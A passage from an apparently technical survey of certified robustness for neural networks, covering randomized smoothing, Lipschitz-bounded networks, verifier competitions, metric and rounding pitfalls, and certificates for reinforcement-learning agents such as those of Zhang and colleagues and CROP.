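| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 52.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 2 | Smoothing, σ = 1 | 56.0% | 24.0% |

On CIFAR-10, smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks now perform about equally well at radii near 0.5. On ImageNet, smoothing is far ahead. Even the 2019 smoothed classifiers certified 37% of images at radius 1, more than the two-billion-weight Lipschitz-bounded network does. However, each of that network's certificates requires only one forward pass and does not depend on random sampling.

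Progress has been slowest for large ℓ∞ balls. Since Gowal and colleagues' interval training, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 50% to 63% at a radius of 2/255, but only from 32% to 35% at 8/255. The best adversarially trained network withstands the known attacks at 8/255 on about 74% of the images, though Brau and colleagues, who quote this figure, note that it has not been proven.

Other researchers work on verifiers, programs that try to prove properties of networks someone else has trained, and compare them in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the latest round, held in Lisbon, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The developers choose their verifiers' settings, and the organizers run every verifier on the same type of cloud hardware, with networks and properties in standard file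 formats. The verifier α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025, according to its developers Zhou, Chavez and colleagues in *Clip-and-Verify*.

α,β-CROWN combines the two older approaches of relaxing the network and splitting it into cases. The two-unit network from the discussion of relaxations shows why this helps. At ε = 0.4, the linear relaxation proves only that the margin is at least 1 − 3ε = −0.2, which certifies nothing. Splitting on the one undecided unit leaves two linear cases, and in both the margin is at least 1 − 2ε = 0.2, so the input has a certificate. In a large network, a verifier computes cheap bounds first and splits only where they fail.

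### Average radius as a score

Many papers on smoothing summarize a curve of certified accuracies in one number, the average certified radius. It is the mean radius over all test inputs, counting misclassified inputs as zero. *Average Certified Radius Is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a trivial classifier can make this number arbitrarily large.

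A classifier that always gives the same answer can have a large average certified radius. In a ten-class test it is right on 10% of inputs, and 100,000 unanimous votes give each of these a radius of about 3.8σ, so the average over all inputs is 0.38σ. Noise never changes its answer, so setting σ to 100 raises the average radius to 38.

The average radius rewards the wrong improvements even in classifiers that aren't designed to exploit it. The radius depends on Φ⁻¹(pA), which rises steeply as pA approaches 1. With σ = 0.5, raising the leading class's share of the vote from 50% to 60% adds 0.13 to the radius, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.38. A training method can therefore raise the average by increasing the radius on easy images and neglecting hard ones. Sun and colleagues found that existing training methods did reduce robustness on hard images while raising the average. They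 then deliberately ignored hard images during training and reached the highest average radius yet reported on CIFAR-10.

The average also depends on how many noisy copies the experimenter can afford, because that number caps the radius of the easiest images.

None of this makes any single certificate false. Certified accuracy at a stated radius is a better measure, because a larger σ does not raise the constant classifier's score. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of pA over the test inputs, so that readers can work out what any number of samples would certify and how many inputs have a pA too low for any certificate.

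### Constant where the true class changes

Certified accuracy assumes that every image in the ball belongs to the same class as the original, which is not always true. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues tested this assumption on a digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.4. They looked for changes within that limit that would make a person read a different digit. The classifier agreed with human labellers on only 60% of the images from their automated search and on 12% of those they altered by hand, about what guessing would achieve.

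This failure is easy to produce with handwritten digits. Their pixels are nearly all black or white, so a classifier can first round every pixel to 0 or 1, which removes a change of 0.4. But a person can see a grey stroke of brightness 0.4 on a black background, and may read a 3 with two such strokes on its left side as an 8, even though the classifier is certified to keep labelling it a 3.

The proof is correct, but the radius was badly chosen. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, a perturbation is too faint to add a stroke that a reader would take for part of the digit. But someone has to choose the radius before certification begins, and no single radius suits every image, because some images lie much closer to another class than others. Training a classifier to give the same answer throughout a ball that is too large for some images teaches it to ignore differences that matter. Ignoring them still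 counts as a success in certified accuracy, because answers within the ball are compared with the original image's label.

### Noise and the ℓ∞ ball

Cohen and colleagues left open whether another kind of noise could certify robustness in ℓ∞ balls as Gaussian noise does in ℓ2 balls. The shape of the noise does matter. For ℓ1 balls, which limit the sum of the absolute changes, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 69.8% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 for uniform noise, and 55.7% for an earlier method that uses Laplace noise. At radius 3, the figures are 29.2% and 6.4%.

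For ℓ∞ balls and large images, several groups proved in 2020 that no noise works well. The version by Blum and colleagues, in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, concerns the ℓp norms with p above 2, a family that approaches ℓ∞ as p grows. Suppose that adding noise η, from any distribution, guarantees a constant answer within an ℓp radius r for every possible base classifier whose top class leads the runner-up by δ. Then, for at least 99% of the d entries of the input,

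average of ηᵢ² ≥ C · d^(1 − 2/p) · r² · (1 − δ)/δ²,

where C is a fixed constant. As p approaches 2, the exponent of d falls to zero and image size stops mattering. For ℓ∞ the exponent is 1, so the typical noise in each entry has to grow in proportion to √d.

A base classifier that looks only at average brightness shows where √d comes from. Suppose the attacker adds r to every entry, which raises the average by r. Independent noise of size σ in each entry mostly cancels out, so it moves the average by only about σ/√d. The noise can hide the attack from this classifier only if σ/√d is at least comparable to r, so σ must be at least about r√d. Noise that brightens or darkens the whole image at once could hide this particular attack, but the attacker could then raise some entries and lower others. The theorem covers all these cases.

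For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, √d is about 388. Hiding changes of 8 brightness levels would require noise about 12 times the full range from black to white, up to a constant factor, and no classifier could recognize anything through that noise.

The theorem applies only to guarantees that hold for every base classifier, so it does not limit methods that analyze the particular network, as certified training does. It also matters less when the images or the changes are small. For CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.43, so the table's 57.0% for smoothing at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 also holds at 2/255, not far below the 63% from certified training. At 8/255, the ℓ2 ball needs a radius of 1.74. Sun and colleagues' dual system certifies about 9% of images at that ℓ2 radius, while certified training reaches 35% at 8/255.

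On full-size ImageNet photographs, where certified training has produced no useful results, smoothing gives better ℓ∞ guarantees despite the barrier. Changing every pixel value by one brightness level produces a change with an ℓ2 length of 1.52. Diffusion denoising with σ = 0.5 certifies 34.8% of photographs at a radius of 1.5, just under that length.

### Rounding errors

Jin and colleagues found inputs inside certified radii where the classifier's prediction changes, which happens because computers round numbers that the theorems treat as exact. Ordinary attacks miss these inputs because the inputs lie just inside the edge of the certified ball, sometimes by a margin that appears only in the 13th decimal place. Their attack moves the original input straight towards the class boundary until it reaches the edge of the ball, then tries many of the neighbouring values that the computer can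 represent.

They show that no fixed reduction of the certified radii is safe, because the error grows with the number of input features and arithmetic operations. In their experiments the error ranged from 10⁻¹³ to 10³, and some attacks still succeeded after they had reduced the radius by 0.1. An error of 10⁻¹³ makes no practical difference to safety, but an error of 0.1 is as large as some reported radii. They therefore recommend interval arithmetic instead.

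Software can also contain simpler mistakes. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier for Lipschitz-bounded networks in Dafny, a programming language that checks programs against formal specifications. This work exposed flaws in the original code for a well-known method for such networks. In one demonstration, that code certified a network on 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although many of the digits had adversarial examples within that distance.

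The power method, a common source of trouble, estimates the norm of a weight matrix by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so if the computer stops at 0.8 when the true norm is 1, the margin rule gives a radius 25% too large. Other algorithms approach the norm from above, so stopping them early is safe. Brau and colleagues add that LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers to save time, which makes its Lipschitz constant depend on the arithmetic of the whole system as well as on the theorem.

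A published certified accuracy is only as reliable as the code that produced it, and little research code has been checked this way. A flaw in the code does not mean the method is wrong, and interval arithmetic and verified code are both available.

### Changes that fall outside a norm ball

Many harmless changes to a picture are very large in any norm. Suppose a photograph shows a white wall next to a black doorway, with a vertical edge 224 pixels tall. Moving the camera so that the edge shifts by one pixel changes 672 values by the full range. That is an ℓ2 distance of about 26, while the largest radius in the table is 2.

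The definition of a certificate allows any perturbation set, and researchers have worked out certificates for several others.

- **Rotations.** A rotation has only one parameter, the angle, so one can smooth over random angles instead of random pixel values. The smoothing formula then gives a radius in degrees. With σ = 10° and pA = 0.9 it would be about 12.8°. The complication is that a computer has to interpolate between pixels, so rotating by 5° twice does not give quite the same picture as rotating by 10° once, and the proof has to bound the difference. Linyi Li and colleagues did this in *TSS* (2021) and certified 30.4% of ImageNet photographs against any rotation of up to 30° either way.
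- **Patches.** An attacker who puts a sticker on a sign can change a few neighbouring pixels as much as they like. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, classify narrow vertical bands of the image separately and take a vote. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 bands of width 4, counting those that wrap around the edge. A patch 5 pixels wide touches at most 8 of them. It can take 8 votes from the leader and give them to a rival, so a lead of more than 16 votes is proof against any such patch. They certified about 58% of images for 5 × 5 patches, with no sampling and so no chance of error from it.
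- **Word substitutions.** Text classifiers turn each word into a list of numbers. If an attacker may replace words with listed synonyms, one can draw a box around the numbers for each word and its synonyms and use interval bounds from there on.
- **Insertions and other edits.** Text certificates can also count edits. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested one for a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. Its certified accuracy was 84.7% for one edit and 14.5% for five. Brau and colleagues describe a version of the Lipschitz rule that measures distance in edits and needs only one pass through the network.

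Each of these certificates covers only one type of change. A classifier certified against rotations of up to 30° may fail on an image that is rotated by 2° and slightly dimmed. Certificates can cover combinations of changes, but each added parameter enlarges the set to be certified and loosens the bounds. Anyone using a certificate still has to know which changes to expect.

### Replacing the vote with something cheaper

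Drawing thousands of noisy copies of each new input takes too long for a car or a busy website, and several 2026 proposals try to avoid it. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* approximates how the noise passes through the network and reports certification nearly ten times faster than with sampling.

Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, train a second network to predict the outcome of the vote from the clean image alone. Because this network sometimes overestimates the vote share, they run the full vote on extra calibration images and find an offset at least as large as the overestimate for nearly all of them. They then subtract this offset from each prediction. If the network predicts a share of 0.95 and the offset is 0.03, they use 0.92, which at σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.70 instead of 0.82. Certified accuracy came within 0.84 percentage points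 of ordinary smoothing, and after about 100,000 inputs the method had saved as much computation as its training used. Its guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration images, so it does not cover inputs that an attacker has already altered.

Zargarbashi and colleagues' November 2026 proposal does cover altered inputs. They replace the certificate with a proxy, a test that takes little compute and approves a prediction when the network scores the predicted class above a threshold λ on a single noisy copy of the input. The hard part is setting λ, which they do once, before the system goes into use.

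1. They collect a few hundred unlabelled images from the same source as future inputs and run the full smoothing certificate on each.
2. If a clean image has a certificate at radius r, no attack of that size can flip its prediction. Harmful approvals can therefore occur only on images without a certificate, so they count how many of these the proxy approves.
3. An attacker may also try to make approval more likely. But "approve or not" is itself a yes-or-no answer under random noise, so the smoothing theorem limits how far its probability can rise. To keep harmful approvals at or below 5% under attack, it is enough to keep them at or below Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ) on the clean calibration images.
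4. They choose the lowest λ that meets this stricter limit.

With σ = 0.5, the limit is 2.7% at a radius of 0.14, 0.4% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. Because the method counts one extra harmful approval as a precaution, showing a rate as low as 0.08% would take about 1,200 calibration images. The experiments used between 200 and 500, which explains why the basic method certified nothing at a radius of 0.75. With the larger system, a version that draws 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image approved 38.9% of predictions at that radius.

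The proxy uses far fewer copies than ordinary smoothing. For a mid-sized ImageNet network at a radius of 0.14, smoothing had a certified accuracy of 56.1% with 2,000 copies, while the proxy achieved 48.5% with 51 copies, 50 to choose the label and one to approve it. At a radius of 0.5, the proxy dropped to 28.0%, compared with 47.6% for smoothing. Running the full certificate only on the inputs the proxy rejects recovered all the lost certificates at 0.14, but was only 2.4 times faster than smoothing alone.

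In return, the user gives up the guarantee for each individual input. An ordinary smoothing certificate limits the chance of error on every input, however strange, whereas the proxy's 5% is an average over future inputs and over the choice of calibration images. An attacker who can choose which images to submit, as well as how to alter them, can look for the ones on which the proxy fails most often.

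The 5% is also a share of all inputs, including those the proxy rejects. At a radius of 0.5, the proxy approved 29% of inputs, so the guarantee would allow about one in six approvals to be harmful. The measured rate was 0.26% of all inputs, or about one in 110 approvals. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for tasks where a known error rate is acceptable, such as checking large image collections or deciding which inputs should get the full certificate.

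## 2019 to 2021: guaranteeing that an agent's action does not change

A policy with only a few actions is a classifier, so the certificates described so far apply to it. If an agent playing a video game moves its paddle up for every picture within a given distance of the current one, an attacker who can alter the picture by at most that distance cannot change the move. This guarantee, called an action certificate, covers only one step of a game that can last thousands.

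Agents were as easy to fool as image classifiers. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied the one-step gradient attack of Goodfellow and colleagues to agents that three different algorithms had trained to play four Atari video games. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) counts this among the first demonstrations that agents are vulnerable to such attacks. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 on the 0–1 scale cut the agent's score by half or more. That change is about a quarter of one brightness level and would be lost to rounding in an ordinary image file, so an attacker would have to alter the network's input directly.

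Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, attacked an agent that plays Pong, a simple table-tennis game. Perturbations chosen to mislead the agent did as much damage as random noise that was orders of magnitude larger. An agent of this type estimates how well the game is going, and an attacker who used that estimate to decide which frames to alter did more damage for the effort than one who altered every frame. Timing gives no such advantage against a classifier of unrelated photographs, because no image affects the later ones.

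### Altered observations, unaltered states

Throughout this section, the attacker changes only what the agent observes. Let s be the true state, π the policy and δ the perturbation. The agent takes the action π(s + δ), but the effect of that action depends on s. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car with a faulty position reading. The car plans its route from the wrong position, but whether it hits a wall depends on its true position.

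If an attacker fails to change the agent's action at a given step, the reward and how the environment moves to its next state are also unchanged. Certifying the action at every step of an episode therefore guarantees that the attacker cannot change the total reward. If even one step lacks a certificate, this guarantee no longer holds, because a different action can lead to states that the original episode never visited.

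### Scores that predict reward

Many agents choose their actions with a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then continues to follow its policy, with later rewards counting for less:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward for this step, r₁ for the next, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If the agent acts as well as possible after the current step, the function satisfies

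Q(s, a) = reward for the step + γ · (average over next states s′ of the highest Q(s′, a′)).

For example, if an action earns 1 point and leads to a state where the best action is worth 5, then with γ = 0.9 the action is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5.

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates Q for each action from an observation. Training moves its outputs towards the right-hand side of this equation, and the agent takes the action with the highest output. The outputs serve as class scores, so an action certificate is a proof that the margin between the best action and the rest stays positive throughout the perturbation set. Unlike an image classifier's scores, the Q estimates also indicate how much worse the other actions are.

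### Taking the action with the best worst case

When a classifier's prediction can't be certified, a person can review the input, but an agent usually has to act immediately. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lütjens, Everett and How (2019) therefore used the proof methods to choose the agent's action rather than to check it.

Their agent is given a bound ε on the error in its observation, so the true state must lie within ε of that observation. For each action, it computes a lower bound on the network's Q-value over all states within that distance, and it takes the action with the highest lower bound.

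Suppose a vehicle can go straight or turn. At a pedestrian's observed position, the network assigns a value of 0.9 to going straight and 0.7 to turning. Over all positions the pedestrian might really be in, the bounds are 0.2 and 1.0 for going straight, and 0.5 and 0.8 for turning. An ordinary agent goes straight, but the robust agent compares the lower bounds and turns, because 0.5 is more than 0.2.

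The bounds come from a backward pass much like Wong and Kolter's, except that every input has its own εᵢ, so the last step subtracts the sum of each εᵢ times the absolute value of that input's weight. A robot needs this because its inputs have different units and different errors. For example, its goal may be exact, while its estimate of a pedestrian's position may be off by 10 centimetres.

*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020), the longer version of the work, adds a bound on how much value the agent can lose by being cautious. By the network's own values, the best action for the true state is worth at most the highest upper bound of any action, and the chosen action is worth at least its own lower bound. In the example, the vehicle loses at most 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 by turning, wherever the pedestrian is. Everett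 and colleagues call this number a certificate, but it differs from an action certificate because it limits how bad the agent's choice can be and still allows that choice to vary across the ball.

### Fewer collisions, and an agent that runs away

Their main test used a simulated vehicle that moved at 1 metre per second, picked one of 11 changes of heading and had to reach a goal without hitting another moving agent. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision. The attacker, or random noise, altered only the other agent's observed position.

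Collisions rose sharply with the size of the errors when the agent had no defence. They fell as Lütjens and colleagues increased the error that the defended agent allowed for. The reward rose too, but only up to an allowance of about 0.1 metres. Beyond that, the agent ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal. This happened partly because a large ball includes situations that training hardly covered, where the network's values are unreliable. But even perfect values could make the agent flee or stop, if every action might lead to a collision from some position in the ball.

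In the pole-balancing task, where the highest possible score is 200, random noise of up to 0.25 in each observed number cut the average score from 199 to 141. The defence raised it to 180 with ε = 0.05. The bounds covered only a small part of the noise, so this improvement is an experimental result that the proof does not explain. Everett and colleagues later tested a deliberate attack of size 0.075, which cut the score from 200 to 105. With ε = 0.1, which was large enough for the ball to contain the true state, the agent scored 200 again.

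They also tried the idea on Pong, with an attacker who shifts the ball's image down by up to 7 pixels. There are so few possible shifts that the agent can run the network on each one and find the worst case exactly. The agent did best when it allowed for a shift about as large as the attacker's, and worse when it allowed for a larger one.

Tighter bounds would have changed little in the collision task. For allowances below 0.1, solving the full linear program led to the same action as the fast version more than 99% of the time. The fast version took about 2 milliseconds per decision, slower than the 0.3 milliseconds for the network alone but quick enough for a moving vehicle.

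### A bound on an estimate

This method bounds the network's estimate of future reward, not the reward itself. If the network's estimate for an action is wrongly 0.9 everywhere in the ball, the agent gets a valid lower bound of 0.9 for an action that may end in a crash. Everett and colleagues state that by Q-values they mean the network's approximation, and that their analysis assumes training has found the true function.

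As a partial repair, they suggest widening every bound by α, if the network's values are never wrong by more than α. The limit on the loss in the example would then grow from 0.5 to 0.5 + 2α. Widening all the bounds equally would not change which action the agent picks, and nobody knows α for a trained network.

The estimates are also too optimistic when an attacker keeps altering observations. The network was trained on correct observations, so it predicts the reward of an agent whose observations are all correct from the next step on. An attacker who also alters the next observation can push the reward below the bound, even if the network has learned to make this prediction perfectly. The defence limits the harm from one altered observation, which may be enough for an occasional sensor fault.

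### Why there may be no best policy

Zhang and colleagues studied an attacker who may alter every observation. They started from the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. They added an adversary, a fixed rule that replaces each true state s with a state from a permitted set B(s) before the agent sees it, and called the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process.

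For a fixed policy, finding the most harmful adversary is an ordinary decision problem with the rewards negated, so standard methods solve it when the number of states is small. Finding the best policy is much harder. An ordinary decision process always has a policy that is at least as good as every other from every starting state, and that policy never needs to act at random. Zhang and colleagues prove that neither statement holds once an adversary controls the observations.

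Their proof is a small example with three states arranged in a circle. In each state the agent can stay or move on to the next one. It earns 1 point for moving on from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. With γ = 0.99, an agent that earns a point at every step collects 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in discounted reward. The adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one.

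- **Move in state 1, stay in states 2 and 3.** This policy earns 100 without an attack and nothing with one. The adversary shows state 2 when the truth is state 1, so the agent stays, and shows state 1 when the truth is state 2 or 3, so the agent moves.
- **Always stay.** The adversary has no influence, because the agent ignores what it sees. The policy earns 100 from states 2 and 3 and nothing from state 1.
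- **Always move.** The agent goes round the circle and earns a point every third step, which is worth about 33 from any start.
- **Toss a coin.** The agent earns half a point per step on average, or 50 from any start.

A policy that is best from every state would have to match the 100 that "always stay" earns from states 2 and 3. Because the adversary can show the agent anything, the agent would have to stay whatever it sees. It would then earn nothing from state 1, where flipping a coin earns 50. So no policy is best from every state, and no policy without randomness does at least as well as flipping a coin from all three.

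The example concerns policies that use only the current observation. An agent with memory could detect that its observations do not match its own actions, but Zhang and colleagues leave policies with memory to later work.

They also prove a limit on the damage. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at a state and at any permitted replacement for it. This distance is 0 when the probabilities agree and 1 when they have no action in common. The most that an adversary can take from the discounted reward is then

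2 · (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) · (largest reward for one step) · D.

For γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor in front of D is about 19,800, but the agent can lose at most 100 in total discounted reward. The bound is therefore informative only when D is below about 0.005. For a DQN agent, which always takes the action with the highest value, D is 0 if its action cannot change in any state and 1 otherwise, so the theorem adds nothing once the action has been certified in every state. The theorem was useful for suggesting what training should aim for.

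### Training for constant actions

For DQN agents, that aim is to keep the preferred action the same throughout B(s). Zhang and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training loss. If a* is the action with the highest Q-value at an unaltered state s, the penalty for s is

the larger of −c and the highest value of Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) over all ŝ in B(s) and all actions a other than a*.

This is the negative of the smallest margin over the set. The penalty stops falling once a* leads by at least c everywhere in the set, so it does not train the agent to widen a lead that is already safe.

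As in certified training for classifiers, an attack estimates the worst point from below, and a relaxation of the network estimates it from above. Zhang and colleagues tried both on four Atari games, changing each pixel by at most one brightness level (an ℓ∞ bound). In Pong, the attack lowered an ordinary agent's score from 21, a perfect win, to −21. In Freeway, where a chicken scores by crossing a busy road, it lowered the score from 34 to 0. Agents trained with the penalty were much more robust.

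| Game | Penalty from an attack: score under attack | Actions certified | Penalty from a relaxation: score without attack | Score under attack | Actions certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 0% | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 23.7 | 0% | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,006 | 0% | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 20,402 | 0% | 44,638 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

The two Pong agents perform equally well under attack, but only the one trained with the relaxation has any certificates. The same pattern occurs with classifiers. In RoadRunner, the attack did no measurable harm to the relaxation-trained agent, although more than half of its actions have no certificate. Some of those actions may stay the same under attack even though this is unproven, and others may change without lowering the score.

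Training with the relaxation slightly lowered the Freeway score without an attack, from 34 for the ordinary agent to 30. Fischer and colleagues had earlier treated a DQN's actions as labels and used certified training to teach a second network to copy them. Their network scored higher in Freeway, with 32.5 under a weaker attack, but only 191 in BankHeist.

In Pong, every action the agent took had a certificate, so its total reward was guaranteed as well. This holds only for the episodes that Zhang and colleagues ran, since another start could lead to frames they had not checked. When n steps lack a certificate and m actions are possible at each, finding the worst total reward requires following up to mⁿ different episodes. With twenty such steps and two possible actions at each, that is about a million episodes. Zhang and colleagues concluded that for most tasks a certified reward, comparable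 to a classifier's certified error, was impossible to obtain.

### Actions on a continuous scale

A steering angle or the force of a robot's motor can take any value in a range. If such an action depends smoothly on the observation, almost any change to the observation moves it slightly, so nobody can prove that it is constant. One can instead prove a number U such that

‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖ ≤ U for every ŝ in B(s).

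A certificate of this kind might guarantee that no permitted error in the camera image changes the steering wheel's angle by more than half a degree. The relaxations that bound a classifier's scores also bound outputs like this angle.

Going from this guarantee to a bound on the reward is harder than with a few fixed actions. An unchanged action has the same consequences as before, but a steering change of half a degree may be harmless on an open road and cause a crash beside a wall. Bounding the reward requires knowing how the environment responds to every action within U of the intended one, and how the error grows over the following steps. Zhang and colleagues left this problem open for all but the simplest environments.

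They trained agents to keep the change in action small. On five simulated control tasks, the proved limits on that change were a few times lower than for ordinary agents. Scores under attack also improved, though not always to a safe level. For a simulated two-legged walker, the strongest attack cut an ordinary agent's score from 4,620 to 914, and cut the score of an agent trained with the relaxation from 4,487 to 2,076.

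The same tests showed again, as with the broken image defences, that a weak attack can make a system look robust. An earlier attack had lowered the ordinary walker's score only to 4,589, so the agent looked almost immune until Zhang and colleagues designed better attacks. A walker given ordinary adversarial training did worse than one with no defence, scoring below zero even without an attack.

### Smoothing an agent's values

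Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, replaced the relaxation with random noise. Their method needs no special training and works for a network of any size. At each step the agent runs its Q-network on many noisy copies of the observation and averages the values for each action:

Q̃(s, a) = average of Q(s + Δ, a), with every entry of Δ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

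It takes the action with the highest average. A classifier's vote shares always lie between 0 and 1, but Q-values can have any range. Suppose they lie between V_min and V_max, and rescale the average for each action to

q(a) = (Q̃(s, a) − V_min) / (V_max − V_min).

As Salman and colleagues had shown, the smoothing formula holds for any function with values between 0 and 1. If a₁ is the best action and a₂ the runner-up, the action therefore stays the same for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

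r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(q(a₁)) − Φ⁻¹(q(a₂))).

With rescaled values of 0.8 and 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.25 × (0.84 − 0) = 0.21. More noise increases the first factor but usually brings the two averages closer together, so the best σ depends on the game.

The averages are estimated from samples, but the count-based bounds for classifiers do not apply because the averages are not shares of votes. Wu and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of bounded numbers is likely to differ from its true value. With 10,000 noisy copies and an error probability α of 0.05, the margin is 0.012 on the 0–1 scale. In the example, lowering 0.8 and raising 0.5 by this amount reduces the radius to 0.19.

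Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstains when the vote is too close, but an agent cannot abstain, so it takes the action with the highest sampled average whether or not the step has a certificate. It can therefore pick the wrong action near the edge of a certified ball, where two actions may be almost tied.

### A range estimated from samples

The true range of a trained Q-network's outputs is unknown, so Wu and colleagues estimate V_min and V_max from the values observed while the agent plays. This seems to leave a gap in the proof, because a value outside the estimated range would violate the theorem's assumption.

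They close the gap by clipping the values before averaging, replacing any value above V_max with V_max and any value below V_min with V_min. The clipped function always lies between V_min and V_max, so the theorem applies to it whatever the two numbers are. The certificate is sound as long as the running agent clips its values in the same way and keeps the same two numbers throughout, but it does not cover an agent that averages the raw values.

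A bad estimate reduces performance instead. If the range is too narrow, say 0 to 10 when two actions have true values of 12 and 15, both average about 10 after clipping and the agent can hardly distinguish them. If the range is too wide, the radii shrink. Doubling the range in the earlier example from 0–1 to 0–2 changes the rescaled values to 0.4 and 0.25 and cuts the radius from 0.21 to 0.11.

Wu and colleagues certified agents from nine training methods. On Freeway, the agents kept playing well under heavy noise, up to σ = 1. RadialRL, which trains against a bound on the worst-case loss, had the largest radii, while ordinary agents did not benefit from more noise. On Pong, a suitable σ was only 0.01 to 0.03. For scale, a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.03 can change one pixel value by about 8 levels out of 255. The relaxation-trained agents of Zhang and colleagues did best on Pong. The radii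 in Pong also rose and fell regularly as the ball went back and forth, so a certificate at one moment of a game is little guide to the next.

### Following every action the attacker could cause

To extend the guarantee from single actions to total reward, Wu and colleagues carry out the search that Zhang and colleagues had thought impractical, but only where the radii make it necessary. The same formula gives a radius for every action, not only the runner-up. Replacing a₂ with the third-best action, for instance, gives the perturbation size below which an attacker cannot make the agent choose that action. At perturbation size ε, the agent could choose its preferred action in a state or any other action whose radius is at most ε.

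The search starts from a fixed first state. It tries each possible action in the environment, records the reward, moves to the next state and repeats this until the episode ends. This produces a tree in which every path from the root to a leaf is an episode the attacker might be able to cause. The lowest total reward among the leaves is a lower bound on what the agent can earn.

In a three-step example episode, an agent chooses between two actions at each step and earns 1 point per step when it is not attacked. Its radii at the three steps are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the attacker may use perturbations of size 0.2.

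1. At the first step, 0.3 is above 0.2, so the action is fixed and earns 1 point.
2. At the second step, 0.1 is below 0.2, so the tree splits. The preferred action earns 1 point. Suppose the other earns nothing.
3. On the original branch, 0.4 is above 0.2, so the last action is fixed and the total is 3.
4. The other branch has reached a new state, so the 0.4 does not apply to it. The search has to compute a new radius there. If this is 0.25, the action is fixed again. Suppose it earns 1 point, for a total of 2.

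The tree has two leaves, and the certified total reward is 2. If the new state's radius were 0.15, that branch would split once more, which might add a leaf with a total of 1 and lower the bound. Therefore, when ε is above the smallest radius along the original episode, the radii along that episode are not enough to compute the bound.

The bound changes only when ε reaches a radius somewhere in the tree. In this example, the bound is 3 for ε below 0.1 and 2 for ε from 0.1 up to 0.25. The program keeps a list of the actions it has ruled out so far, sorted by radius, and next extends the tree from the action with the smallest radius. One run therefore gives the bound for a series of perturbation sizes.

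The guarantee holds against an attacker who watches the game and adapts, because the tree includes every action that any permitted perturbation could cause at each step.

### Freeway, Pong and the size of the tree

Wu and colleagues ran the search on the first 200 steps of a game, using 10,000 noisy copies of each state. On Freeway, RadialRL again had the highest bounds, followed by the two kinds of agent from Zhang and colleagues. Larger σ gave higher bounds on Freeway against large perturbations. On Pong, the search proved a reward above zero only for small σ and a narrow range of small perturbations.

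They also attacked the agents from the same starting states. The score under attack never fell below the bound, and it equalled the bound over a wide range of perturbation sizes, so no higher bound was possible there. Some agents with the same score under attack had very different bounds.

The search requires a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. It must also be able to return to an earlier state and try another action. The Atari games allow this because fixing the random seed at the start makes them deterministic. A real street does not allow it, and a guarantee computed in a simulation applies to the street only to the extent that the simulation is accurate. Even in a game, the bound covers only one starting state and seed.

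In the worst case, the tree grows exponentially. If two actions were possible at each of 200 steps, it would have 2²⁰⁰ leaves, or about 10⁶⁰. If a game has no negative rewards, the search can abandon a branch as soon as its total reward reaches the lowest total found so far. Wu and colleagues used this shortcut by scoring a lost ball as zero instead of as a negative reward. They still advise against the method for long episodes or large sets of actions.

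A large tree also weakens the statistical guarantee. Each radius may be wrong with probability α, and Wu and colleagues give the whole bound a confidence of (1 − α)^N, where N is the number of states in the tree that the attacker might alter. With their α of 0.05, this is 60% for 10 states and 0.6% for 100. Their definition of the guarantee lets the attacker alter every step, though they say an attacker can usually alter only a few.

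The remedy is to choose a smaller α, which barely reduces the radius. With α = 0.0005, the confidence for 100 states is 95%, and the radius in the earlier example falls from 0.19 to 0.18. The number of branches has no such easy remedy. For longer episodes, Wu and colleagues offer a different bound, which is based on adding noise to a whole episode at once and needs no tree.

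## 2021: guaranteeing total reward against an adversary that adapts

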